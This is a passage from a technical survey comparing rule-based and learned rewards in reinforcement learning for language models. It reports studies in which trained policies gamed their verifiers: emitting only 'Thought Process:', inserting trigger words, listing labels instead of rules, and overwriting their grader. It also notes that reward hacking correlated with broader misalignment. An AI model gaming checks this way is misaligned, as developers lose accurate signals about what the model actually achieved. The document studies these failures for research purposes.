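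Better accuracy on fixed responses didn't guarantee a better reward. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to verify answers, which raised its average recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier, and the verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's assessment. The same setup with the original model showed no sign of this exploitation. In separate tests with patterns such as empty characters and garbled text, verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were easy to fool, while those that only output a verdict were much harder to fool.

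In the best-known failure, Zhao and colleagues (2025, cited by Gupta and Joshi) trained a policy against an LLM judge that tended to approve responses that began like reasoning. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

If errors strike at random, their effect on the update is easy to work out. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate. A correct response earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the average gap between them is

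$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

instead of 1. When $J$ is positive, correct responses still earn more on average, so training should move in the right direction but more slowly. At zero the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers. The table gives $J$ for three real verifiers whose error rates Gupta and Joshi collected, and for rewards that are flipped at random 40% of the time.

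| Verifier | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| 40% random flips | 40% | 40% | 0.20 |

The first two rows come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). The reward model's figures come from a different test, in which the wrong responses were artificially corrupted answers.

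Some policies learn well even when many of their rewards are wrong. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still went from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4. The formula predicts slower learning at that value, not collapse, so the result also depends on the model.

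Errors that the policy can trigger at will are much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues (2026), again as reported by Gupta and Joshi, trained models on arithmetic with an otherwise exact verifier. When the verifier also accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the exact version. With a similar flaw triggered by the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The models did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

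A low error rate measured before training is little reassurance. A verifier may wrongly accept only one in a thousand of the starting policy's responses, but if those responses share a feature, training makes that feature more common. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* proposes looking for such flaws before training by generating many responses and comparing the verifier's decisions with a stricter verifier's. The paper cautions that finding no false positives among the generated cases doesn't rule them out elsewhere.

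### Right answers from unsound reasoning

An answer matcher gives full reward to a correct number however the policy reached it. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines correct answers reached through faulty reasoning in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained only on whether its final answers were correct. Four annotators sorted the faults into six kinds.

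| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares a rule for all $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right value after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and it happens to be | 18 |
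| Irrelevant error | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These faults aren't equally serious. A student might lose one mark for forgetting to rule out zero, whereas cancelling digits is nonsense that gives the right answer by luck.

The miracle steps suggested that the model could produce the answer without deriving it. To examine this, Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer, with no working, and collected its 64 most likely attempts. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of fault. Sixty-four random guesses at an AIME answer would include the correct one about 6% of the time.

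The researchers think the model had memorised many answers during its original training. They acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation, and that easy problems or good estimates may also contribute. An answer check rewards a recalled answer as much as a derived one, so it does not discourage recall.

Some larger models made similar mistakes. On 32 questions, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 correct answers for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The researchers had chosen questions that their small model answered correctly only by unsound reasoning, so these rates are probably much higher than on ordinary problems.

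The usual measures don't show this because they count only correct answers. Given up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the small model produced a correct answer with sound reasoning on only 26.7% of the problems. Counting correct answers regardless of reasoning gave a result 31.2 percentage points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning, and its judgments agreed well but not perfectly with those of the human annotators.

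Multiple-choice questions make lucky answers even more common, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, describe two exploits in medical question answering. Some responses had only a bare answer inside the reasoning tags, and others had their reasoning outside the tags.

Their remedy adds a penalty for reasoning that closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and another for long text before the opening tag. They report better formatting and less reward hacking, with good accuracy. The new rules have gaps too. The formula for the main reward specifies no value for a correct answer in the wrong format, and an unusually phrased bare answer might escape the first penalty.

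### Tests passed without solving the task

Test suites tend to err in the opposite direction from answer matchers, by accepting incorrect programs. Suppose a task asks for a function that sums the primes below $n$, and the tests check only $n = 10$ and $n = 20$. A program that returns 17 for the first, 77 for the second and 0 for everything else passes both tests and gets full reward.

Real test suites have such gaps. Rajan (2026), cited by Gupta and Joshi, used an automated attacker to search for wrong fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. It succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, or 18.4% when allowed only one attempt. A language model wrote replacement tests meant to close these gaps, but 61.9% of them were defective and rejected even the correct fix.

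A policy won't necessarily learn to write wrong programs just because the tests can pass them. In another study in the survey, gaps in the tests of MBPP, a programming dataset, inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps. Only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed stricter ones were actually wrong.

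Policies learned to game a logic task. Helff and colleagues (2026) asked models for a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but their verifier checked only whether the labels were correct. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the examples with their labels instead of finding a rule.

The most direct exploit is to change the verifier. Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini on programming tasks where the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. The policy ended up overwriting the grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that only two of eight models learned to hack in a similar set-up. Developers can block this exploit by keeping the tests where the policy can't write to them, but any gaps in the tests remain.

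### Improvement under random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised a different doubt about rule-based rewards in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. (This is a different group from the Shao and colleagues who introduced GRPO.) Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers added 24.6 points and rewarding the format alone added 16.4, in the version of the results quoted by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu.

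Part of the gain may come from measuring the starting score too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper of the same name, notes that critics put the untrained model's accuracy at 64.3%, not 49.4%. From that higher starting point, random rewards would have added about 6 points and correct ones about 14. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the standard chat template, which marks where each speaker's text begins, greatly lowers the base model's score. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model getting used to the test's format.

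On average, a random reward should have no effect on the policy, because it doesn't depend on the response. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the remaining gain to the clip that GRPO inherits from PPO, which affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. If the clip allows a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 5% reaches the limit at 6%, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. One of this model's habits was reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to go with correct answers.

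*Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests contamination as an explanation, meaning that the model's training data included the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark that could not have been in either model's training data, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

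*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper calculates that the clip's bias is too small to matter and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its probability. The paper also states that its training datasets aren't among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but the model may still have seen the test problems.

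A later experiment suggests that the prompt matters as well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. In OLMo-2, Qwen and Llama models, the results depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper's interpretation is that the prompt draws out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce.

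These explanations could all be partly right. Correct rewards are still useful, since they did better in the original experiment and were the only ones that worked reliably on the new benchmark. But a higher score after training isn't enough to show that the rule's judgements caused the improvement. AIME 2024 is also older than R1-Zero's base model, though the base model's developers report taking steps against contamination. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparison runs with random and format-only rewards on more than one family of models.

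### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

Learning to hack a reward may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tracked models' scores on tests of misaligned behaviour, or behaviour their developers did not intend. The scores rose clearly when a model began to hack its reward, with no such rise in models that never learned to hack.

This is a correlation between runs, but the researchers also trained some models with prompts that presented hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. These models scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that never hacked. The wider misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on whether the model learns to see hacking as forbidden.

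The researchers also tried to instil the same idea beforehand by training a model on synthetic documents. The model then endorsed the idea when questioned directly and even in debate, but it still became misaligned. Until developers have a dependable remedy, a gap in a test suite can lead to a misaligned model as well as wrong programs.

### An exact check of the wrong property

Formal proof checking is about as exact as a rule can be. In the Lean proof language, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows, but it can't check whether the formal statement expresses what was intended. If someone accidentally writes a theorem about whole numbers that are both below 3 and above 5, Lean will accept a trivial proof, because no such numbers exist. An audit of five Lean benchmarks, cited by Gupta and Joshi, reported 4,833 problems, including empty statements like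 this one and others that nobody could prove.

If a verifier rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", a better program can fix the error. But improving how the verifier compares answers won't stop it from accepting a correct answer that follows meaningless working, because it checks only the final answer. To catch such cases, developers have to check something else, such as the reasoning, which usually requires people or another model.

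The error rate of a rule therefore depends on what counts as correct. Huang and colleagues measured a precision above 99% because they checked only whether the final answer was right. Mang and colleagues also required sound reasoning, so they counted some responses with correct final answers as false positives.

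## Learned and rule-based rewards compared on the same task

DeepSeek-R1-Zero did well with rule-based rewards alone, but its results can't show how a learned reward would have done on the same problems. To find out, researchers have to train the same model at least twice, changing only the reward.

### What a fair comparison needs

The learned-reward run and the rule-based run should start from the same model and use the same prompts, training algorithm and number of samples per prompt. They should also use the same total compute, including the compute for scoring responses and producing labels for the reward model. Researchers have to put equal effort into tuning both, because a KL penalty that suits an answer check may be too weak for a reward model that the policy can exploit. If they save several checkpoints of each policy, they should choose among them without using the test problems.

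The rewards may also draw on different information. An answer check uses one known answer per problem, while a process reward model (PRM) may have been trained on thousands of human judgements about individual steps. If training with the PRM gives better results, the extra labels could be the reason.

The final measure has to be independent of both rewards, because a policy tends to do well on whatever it was trained on. Most comparisons in mathematics use accuracy on new problems, which applies the same answer check to a test set. This favours the policy trained on that check and doesn't measure how sound the reasoning is. Using the reward model's score instead would favour the policy trained on the reward model. Having people check the reasoning is closer to neutral, but it takes far more work.

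### Three early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7,100 grade-school problems from GSM8K. They used expert iteration instead of a policy gradient. In each of five rounds, the model generated 96 solutions to every problem, a scorer selected which to keep, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those.

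The scorer was an answer check, an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM). With the answer check, the program kept a random correct solution. With the ORM, it kept the highest-scoring solution, and with the PRM, it kept the highest-scoring of 96 candidates for each next step. The ORM was trained on answer checks of the model's own solutions. The PRM started as a copy of the ORM and was then trained on human labels for 1,560 solutions.

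The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for models that had first imitated human-written solutions.

| Scorer during training | One greedy answer | Most common of 96 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 22.3 |
| Answer check | 35.0 | 20.2 |
| ORM | 31.2 | 17.8 |
| PRM | 34.4 | 17.6 |

The ORM did better than the answer check, even though its training labels came only from that check. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The ORM's predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. Recognising a faulty step is probably easier for a model than computing the answer. The ORM could therefore give higher rewards to solutions with sound steps, whereas the answer check gave the same reward to every solution with a correct answer.

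People also checked the reasoning in 200 correctly answered problems per model. One model trained on answer checks worked out that a man used six face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled the number to get the correct total for two days. For models that had started from a prompt with five worked examples, the rate of such errors was 12.4% after training with the answer check and 5.5% after training with the ORM. (The ORM also chose the final solutions in both cases.)

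That gap is less certain than it looks, because the raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters marked it, the answer check does slightly better, at 2.1% against 2.6%. If one rater is enough, it does much worse, at 22.8% against 8.4%. For models that had first imitated human solutions, the choice of reward made little difference to the average rates, which were 3.7% with the answer check, 3.4% with the ORM and 3.8% with the PRM. Uesato and colleagues also chose the best of the five rounds by its error on the test problems, which makes all the final-answer results look a little too good.

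DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, compared several ways of training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. One run repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, selected by checking their answers. Two others used GRPO with reward models whose training labels came from known answers. One reward model scored each step, and the other scored the whole response. Both GRPO runs did better than the fine-tuning run, and step scores worked better than whole-response scores.

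This comparison doesn't show that the learned reward was better than the rule, because the training algorithm changed too. Fine-tuning reinforces every correct solution equally and ignores the wrong ones, while GRPO also makes low-scoring solutions less likely. A GRPO run with the answer check as its reward would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a cleaner test of whether a preference reward model improves on an answer check. The developers trained an intermediate version of Tulu 3 on GSM8K with PPO, giving 10 points for each correct answer. They tried six KL penalty strengths, with and without extra points from a reward model trained on general preferences. The answer check alone gave better GSM8K results. Adding the reward model's scores made the results noisier, especially the average across all the developers' tests.

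They published these results as a graph without exact figures. They also didn't train on the reward model alone, so the experiment shows that adding its scores to an answer check didn't help, but not how well the scores would have worked by themselves. The reward model did help as a starting point for PPO's value model, since PPO worked best when the value model began as a copy of the reward model instead of the policy.

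The developers also found that weakening the KL penalty usually lowered the average score across all their tests, even when the answer check was the only reward. GSM8K scores alone would not have shown this drop.

### Step rewards without a reward model

A program can sometimes score the steps too. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO for 580 steps. Their process reward is the share of a solution's calculations that match those in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They compared this reward with an answer check and three weighted mixtures of the two.

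| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75 |

A gap of 10 points on 1,319 test problems is too large to be due to chance in the choice of problems, although two training runs with the same reward can also differ. The step reward produced the better result even though the final measure gave the answer check an advantage. One plausible reason is that a small model often gets a problem wrong in all five attempts of a group, and the answer check then provides no learning signal. The step reward can still distinguish a solution with three correct calculations from one with none.

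The accuracy gain didn't come with better reasoning. On a sample of 45 problems, Palandye and colleagues rated 22% of the solutions from the model trained only on the step reward as logically valid, compared with 40% for the answer check and 60% for the mixture with a weight of 0.9 on steps. Its solutions also differed most from the reference length, by about 6.5 steps on average. These figures contradict the abstract's claim that the step reward leads to more valid steps and more accurate lengths. The sample is small, but repeating steps or adding unnecessary ones would be a familiar way to exploit a step reward.

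Both rewards in this experiment are rule-based, so it compares scoring steps with scoring answers and doesn't test learned rewards against rule-based ones. The step reward also used the reference solutions, which contain much more information than the final answers.

In *GRPO-VPS*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive step rewards from the policy itself, using only the known final answer. They cut each response into segments, append the correct answer after each one, and measure the probability that the policy gives it. A segment's reward is the change in that probability. If the probability is 10% before any reasoning and 30%, 25% and 80% after three segments, the rewards are 0.20, −0.05 and 0.55. They multiply each reward by 1.2 and add it to the response's ordinary advantage. If the response is correct and so is half its group, that advantage is 0.5 in their version of GRPO, so the three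 segments get advantages of 0.74, 0.44 and 1.16.

They also trained a version with step scores from Skywork-o1, a published PRM. They class this version among methods that go beyond outcome rewards, so it probably used the answer check as well. All the runs used the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, with four attempts at each problem.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
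|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| Answer check | 41.0 | 51.2 |
| Skywork step scores | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| Answer check and change in probability | 43.6 | 52.3 |

The learned step scores made little difference on average. The small model's slight drop comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On the other three tests, the Skywork scores raised the model's average by 1.8 points. At 7 billion parameters, the results for the Skywork scores and the method of Wang and colleagues are too close to tell which is better.

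Training only on the changes in probability, without the answer check, gave 50.1% accuracy on MATH, compared with 68.8% for the answer check alone and 72.0% for both. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the lack of a signal about the whole solution. Each segment also receives credit only for the change it produces itself, so a step that prepares a later breakthrough may receive almost none.

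*GRPO-VPS* also reports an average of 50.1% on the four tests for PRIME, which did better than the paper's own 7-billion-parameter model on three of them and much worse on AIME. This comparison can't show which reward is better, because the PRIME figure is for a published model that other researchers had trained from a different starting point on different data.

### A learned step reward that beat the answer check

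The strongest claim for learned rewards comes from *Linking Process to Outcome*, which introduces a conditional reward model (CRM). For each step $t$, the model predicts $h_t$, the probability that the solution first goes wrong there, given that it was still on track before. The step's reward is

$$r_t = \log(1-h_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

The product of $1 - h$ over all steps is the predicted probability that the whole solution is correct. If three steps have $h$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, that probability is 0.405, and the step rewards, $\ln(1 - h)$, are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.11. Ten harmless extra steps with $h = 0.1$ would lower the total reward by about 1.05, whereas padding a solution raises the total when the reward is a sum of ordinary step scores.

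The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 problems with several rewards. Their ordinary PRM had the same starting model and training data as the CRM. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with greedy decoding.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
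| CRM | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 67.5 |
| Answer check | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 16.6 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| CRM and answer check | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 26.6 | 33.3 | 72.5 |

The CRM did better than the answer check on every test, even though the final measure favoured the answer check. The most striking gap, 13.3 points on AIME 2024, is four problems out of 30. Adding the answer check lowered that score by three problems but raised all the others, which also suggests that the AIME figures are mostly noise. On the three largest tests, the CRM had a consistent but small lead of 1.3 to 1.6 points, which on MATH-500 amounts to eight problems.

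Reinforcement learning with the CRM didn't require known answers, but training the CRM did, because the step labels in its training dataset, *Math-Shepherd*, depend on them. The method is therefore useful for transferring what the CRM learned from those problems to new ones that have no answer key, but it still requires a related task that has one.

The result also depended heavily on the form of the reward. Rewarding each step with $1-h_t$ led the policy to exploit the reward, and accuracy on MATH-500 ended at 71.4%. Using the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores as the reward led to the same accuracy. Responses became very short in both cases. This makes sense for the logarithm, because each extra step lowers the total reward. But $1-h_t$ should have encouraged longer responses, so something else in the set-up must have favoured short ones.

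### Faulty verifiers against an exact standard

In all of these experiments, researchers could only estimate how far the reward was from what they wanted. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the gold reward exactly. The policy has to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, based on ten features such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can list every minimal set of features that settles a decision.

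The gold reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a sufficient set that the explanation cites). If three features decide a case, an explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. If it cites eight features, including those three, precision falls to 0.375 and the score to about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps on deliberately flawed versions of this reward, while using the exact version to score every response. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

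| Reward used in training | Gold score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact, but with one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Exact, but with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678, 0.648 |

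The policy learned to cite more unnecessary features when trained with either of the two rewards that ignored them. In the first run with the reward for settling the decision, the average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and the training reward on new cases was 0.940 even though the gold score had fallen to 0.667. Random errors lowered the gold score about as much, but in those runs the training reward was lower than the gold score, so a developer would have had reason to look for a problem.

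Rewarding only the decision failed because the policy almost always gave the right decision already. All the responses in a group therefore earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

The run that used a language model, Claude Haiku, as the verifier ended close to the average of the two exact runs. This fits the researchers' earlier finding that the language model preferred the worse of two explanations 9% of the time, compared with about 50% for the decision-only rule. The learned verifier therefore did no visible harm on this task, while some hand-written rules did a lot of harm, though there was only one run with the language model.

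In a repeat of the experiment with different software and a second model, the reward for settling the decision again did harm in all ten runs, and in seven the harm was clearly larger than the measurement error. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the explanations tested accounted for the difference, so the kind of failure seems more predictable than its size.

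### The results side by side

| Study | Model and task | Rewards compared | Outcome | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B, GSM8K | Answer check, ORM, PRM | Learned rewards gave fewer wrong answers | Human labels for the PRM, way of picking solutions |
| DeepSeek's GRPO experiment | 1.3B, mathematics | Answer check, learned response scores, learned step scores | Learned step scores did best | Training algorithm |
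| *Tulu 3* | Intermediate Tulu 3 model, GSM8K | Answer check with and without preference scores | Answer check alone did better | Relative weight of the preference scores |
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5B, GSM8K | Answer check, match with reference steps, mixtures | Step matching did best on accuracy | Step reward used reference solutions |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5B and 7B, MATH | Answer check, learned step scores, change in probability | Learned scores made little difference | Data behind the published PRM |
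| *Linking Process to Outcome* | 7B, mathematics | Answer check, PRM, CRM | CRM slightly ahead, PRM behind | Extra labelled data for the learned rewards |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | 4B, explaining access decisions | Exact rule, flawed rules, language model | Rules that ignored padding did harm, the language model didn't | Only one run with the language model |

### Why the results differ

The clearest disagreement is probably due to what the reward models had learned. The ORM that helped in Uesato and colleagues' experiment had learned from solutions to the same kind of problem, so it could help identify which solutions with correct answers also had sound reasoning. Tulu 3's reward model had learned general preferences, so when two solutions are both correct, its scores may mostly reflect their style, which would add noise to training on arithmetic.

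How step scores are turned into rewards also matters. The ordinary PRM and the CRM learned from the same data, but on MATH-500 the PRM ended 4.6 points below the answer check and the CRM ended 1.6 points above it. This agrees with the results for PURE and for the Clip and Delta corrections, where changing how training used the scores stopped or delayed the collapse.

Step rewards may help weaker models more, because weaker models more often fail a problem in every attempt. The probability signal added 2.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.1 at 7 billion, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model had the largest gain in any of these experiments. But with the Skywork scores, the smaller model got slightly worse and the larger one slightly better. The studies used different rewards and problems, so model size alone can't account for the differences.

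Short runs favour learned rewards, because the policy has less time to find their flaws. Uesato and colleagues trained for five rounds and found in early tests that retraining the reward model between rounds made no significant difference when the policy had first been trained to imitate human solutions. In PRIME's much longer runs, a frozen reward model became steadily less accurate. DeepSeek's researchers got better results from a 7-billion-parameter model when they retrained the reward model on the policy's new solutions, with most of the improvement in the first round. None of these experiments included an answer check and varied training length and retraining separately, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement these two factors explain.

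### Beyond mathematics

Six of the seven studies compare these rewards on mathematics, where checking the answer is unusually reliable, and none compares them on programming or open-ended writing. In mathematics, wrong reasoning tends to produce a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues expect this link to be weaker elsewhere. For example, a system trained on user satisfaction might raise its ratings by manipulating people.

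Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on questions from many subjects but did not compare the answer check with a learned reward. With the answer check, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 70.1% to 75.5% in mathematics but fell from 24.8% to 22.1% in law. Results from mathematics may therefore not hold in other subjects, even when the questions have known answers.

Letters and stories have no answer key, so a rule can check only features such as length or format. A policy trained on such a rule would probably produce worse writing than one trained on a reasonable preference model, but that result would reveal little about learned rewards in general. A more useful experiment would train policies on several learned rewards and have people who supplied none of the training labels judge the writing.

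## Combining learned and rule-based rewards, and falling back from one to the other

A chat model may have to both solve equations and write letters, so its developers usually need a rule for some prompts and a learned score for others. The table lists the five basic ways to use the two together. In it, $c$ is the rule's result for a response (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), $s$ is the learned score and $w$ is a weight.

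| Arrangement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Routing by task | $c$ on prompts that a rule can check, $s$ on the others |
| Adding | $c + w\,s$ |
| Gating | $c\,(1 + w\,s)$, so the learned score counts only if the rule passes |
| Overriding | A fixed value if the rule reaches a verdict, $s$ if it doesn't |
| Fallback | One scorer normally, the other if the first is missing, fails or isn't trusted on the prompt |

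Developers often combine learned and rule-based rewards. PURE's most accurate runs, for example, used a learned model's step scores on every problem and added a rule-based answer check on a tenth of them.

### Adding scores on different scales

Adding the learned and rule-based rewards is the easiest arrangement to get wrong, because a raw reward-model score has no natural unit. Suppose four responses to a mathematics problem get the following scores, and only A is correct. In the right-hand columns, each model score has been mapped to between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, then multiplied by 0.3.

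| Response | Correctness | Raw model score | Sum | Advantage | Squashed score × 0.3 | New sum | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.71 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.61 | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.32 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.61 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.78 |

With raw scores, the wrong response B ranks first, and GRPO makes the correct response less likely. After squashing and weighting, the learned score can add at most 0.3 points, so it cannot outweigh the 1 point for a correct answer.

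Besides giving both scores the same spread, the program has to keep the weight small. If it standardises each column within the group and then adds them with equal weight, A gets 0.92 and B gets 1.06, so B still comes first.

A small weight also limits the learned score's influence only in groups that contain both correct and wrong responses. If A weren't in the group, B's advantage would be 1.31 whether the weight were 0.3 or 0.003, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the weight cancels out. On problems that the policy always fails, the learned score alone therefore determines the advantages. Gating prevents this by giving every wrong response a reward of zero, but it doesn't help when all the responses are correct, because the learned score then determines the advantages regardless of its weight. Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, keeps the learned score's influence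 small in both cases.

*AutoRule* (2025) adds a rule-based reward to a reward model's score and subtracts a KL penalty. The rule-based reward is the share of $K$ rules that a response satisfies, as judged by a language model. As the formula is written, this share adds at most 1 point, so a gap of more than 1 point between two responses' reward-model scores outweighs all the rules combined.

Penalties can cause the same problem. Tarek and Beheshti subtract weighted penalties from the reward for a correct medical answer. If both penalties apply and together subtract more than 1 point, a correct answer can score below a wrong one that is perfectly formatted.

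Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends making the reward conditional on correctness once a policy has learned to exploit a sum of several rewards. The book draws on training runs with one or a few GPUs, including one where the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This is a practitioner's advice, not the result of a controlled comparison.

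### Routing in DeepSeek-R1

Routing each prompt to one scorer avoids the scale problem within a group. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so all the scores it compares come from the same scorer.

*DeepSeek-R1-Zero* used only rules, but DeepSeek's developers trained R1 in two reinforcement-learning stages, and the second mixed both kinds of reward. *DeepSeek-R1* writes its reward as a sum:

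$$r = r_{\text{reasoning}} + r_{\text{general}} + r_{\text{language}}$$

In practice, the first two terms applied to different prompts. Mathematics, coding and logic prompts used the rules from R1-Zero. General prompts used the helpfulness or the safety reward model, plus a format check. The language-consistency reward applied to both.

The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers included general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on the preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, as it had with the helpfulness model. Like early stopping, this limits how long the policy can learn to exploit flaws in the reward models, in this case to less than a quarter of the stage. The policy also learns from the more reliable reward first.

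The developers also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how often the policy picks less likely tokens, from 1 to 0.7. Higher temperatures at this stage produced incoherent text.

### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

A reward model trained only on helpfulness may prefer a clear answer to a dangerous request over a refusal. Human safety labels can correct this, but updating them is slow and raters don't always follow the intended policy. In one experiment at OpenAI, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere.

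Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, instead split the policy into short yes-or-no statements called propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology" or "Response contains judgmental language". A language model grades each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a number $\phi_i$. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

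These rewards use a learned model to apply rules that people write. Despite the name, they are not rule-based in the sense used so far, because no fixed program judges the response.

The researchers solved the scale problem by fitting the weights $w_i$ so that the total reward ranked sample responses correctly. For a request that the model should refuse, they generated one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as lecturing, and one response with the forbidden content.

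Suppose the helpfulness model gives 4 points to instructions for a crime, 1 to a polite refusal and 1.5 to a refusal with a lecture. Adding fitted weights of −6 for forbidden content, −2 for judgmental language and +1 for refusing would change these scores to −2, 2 and 0.5, putting the polite refusal first. Because the weights are fitted using the helpfulness model's scores, changing that model may require new weights.

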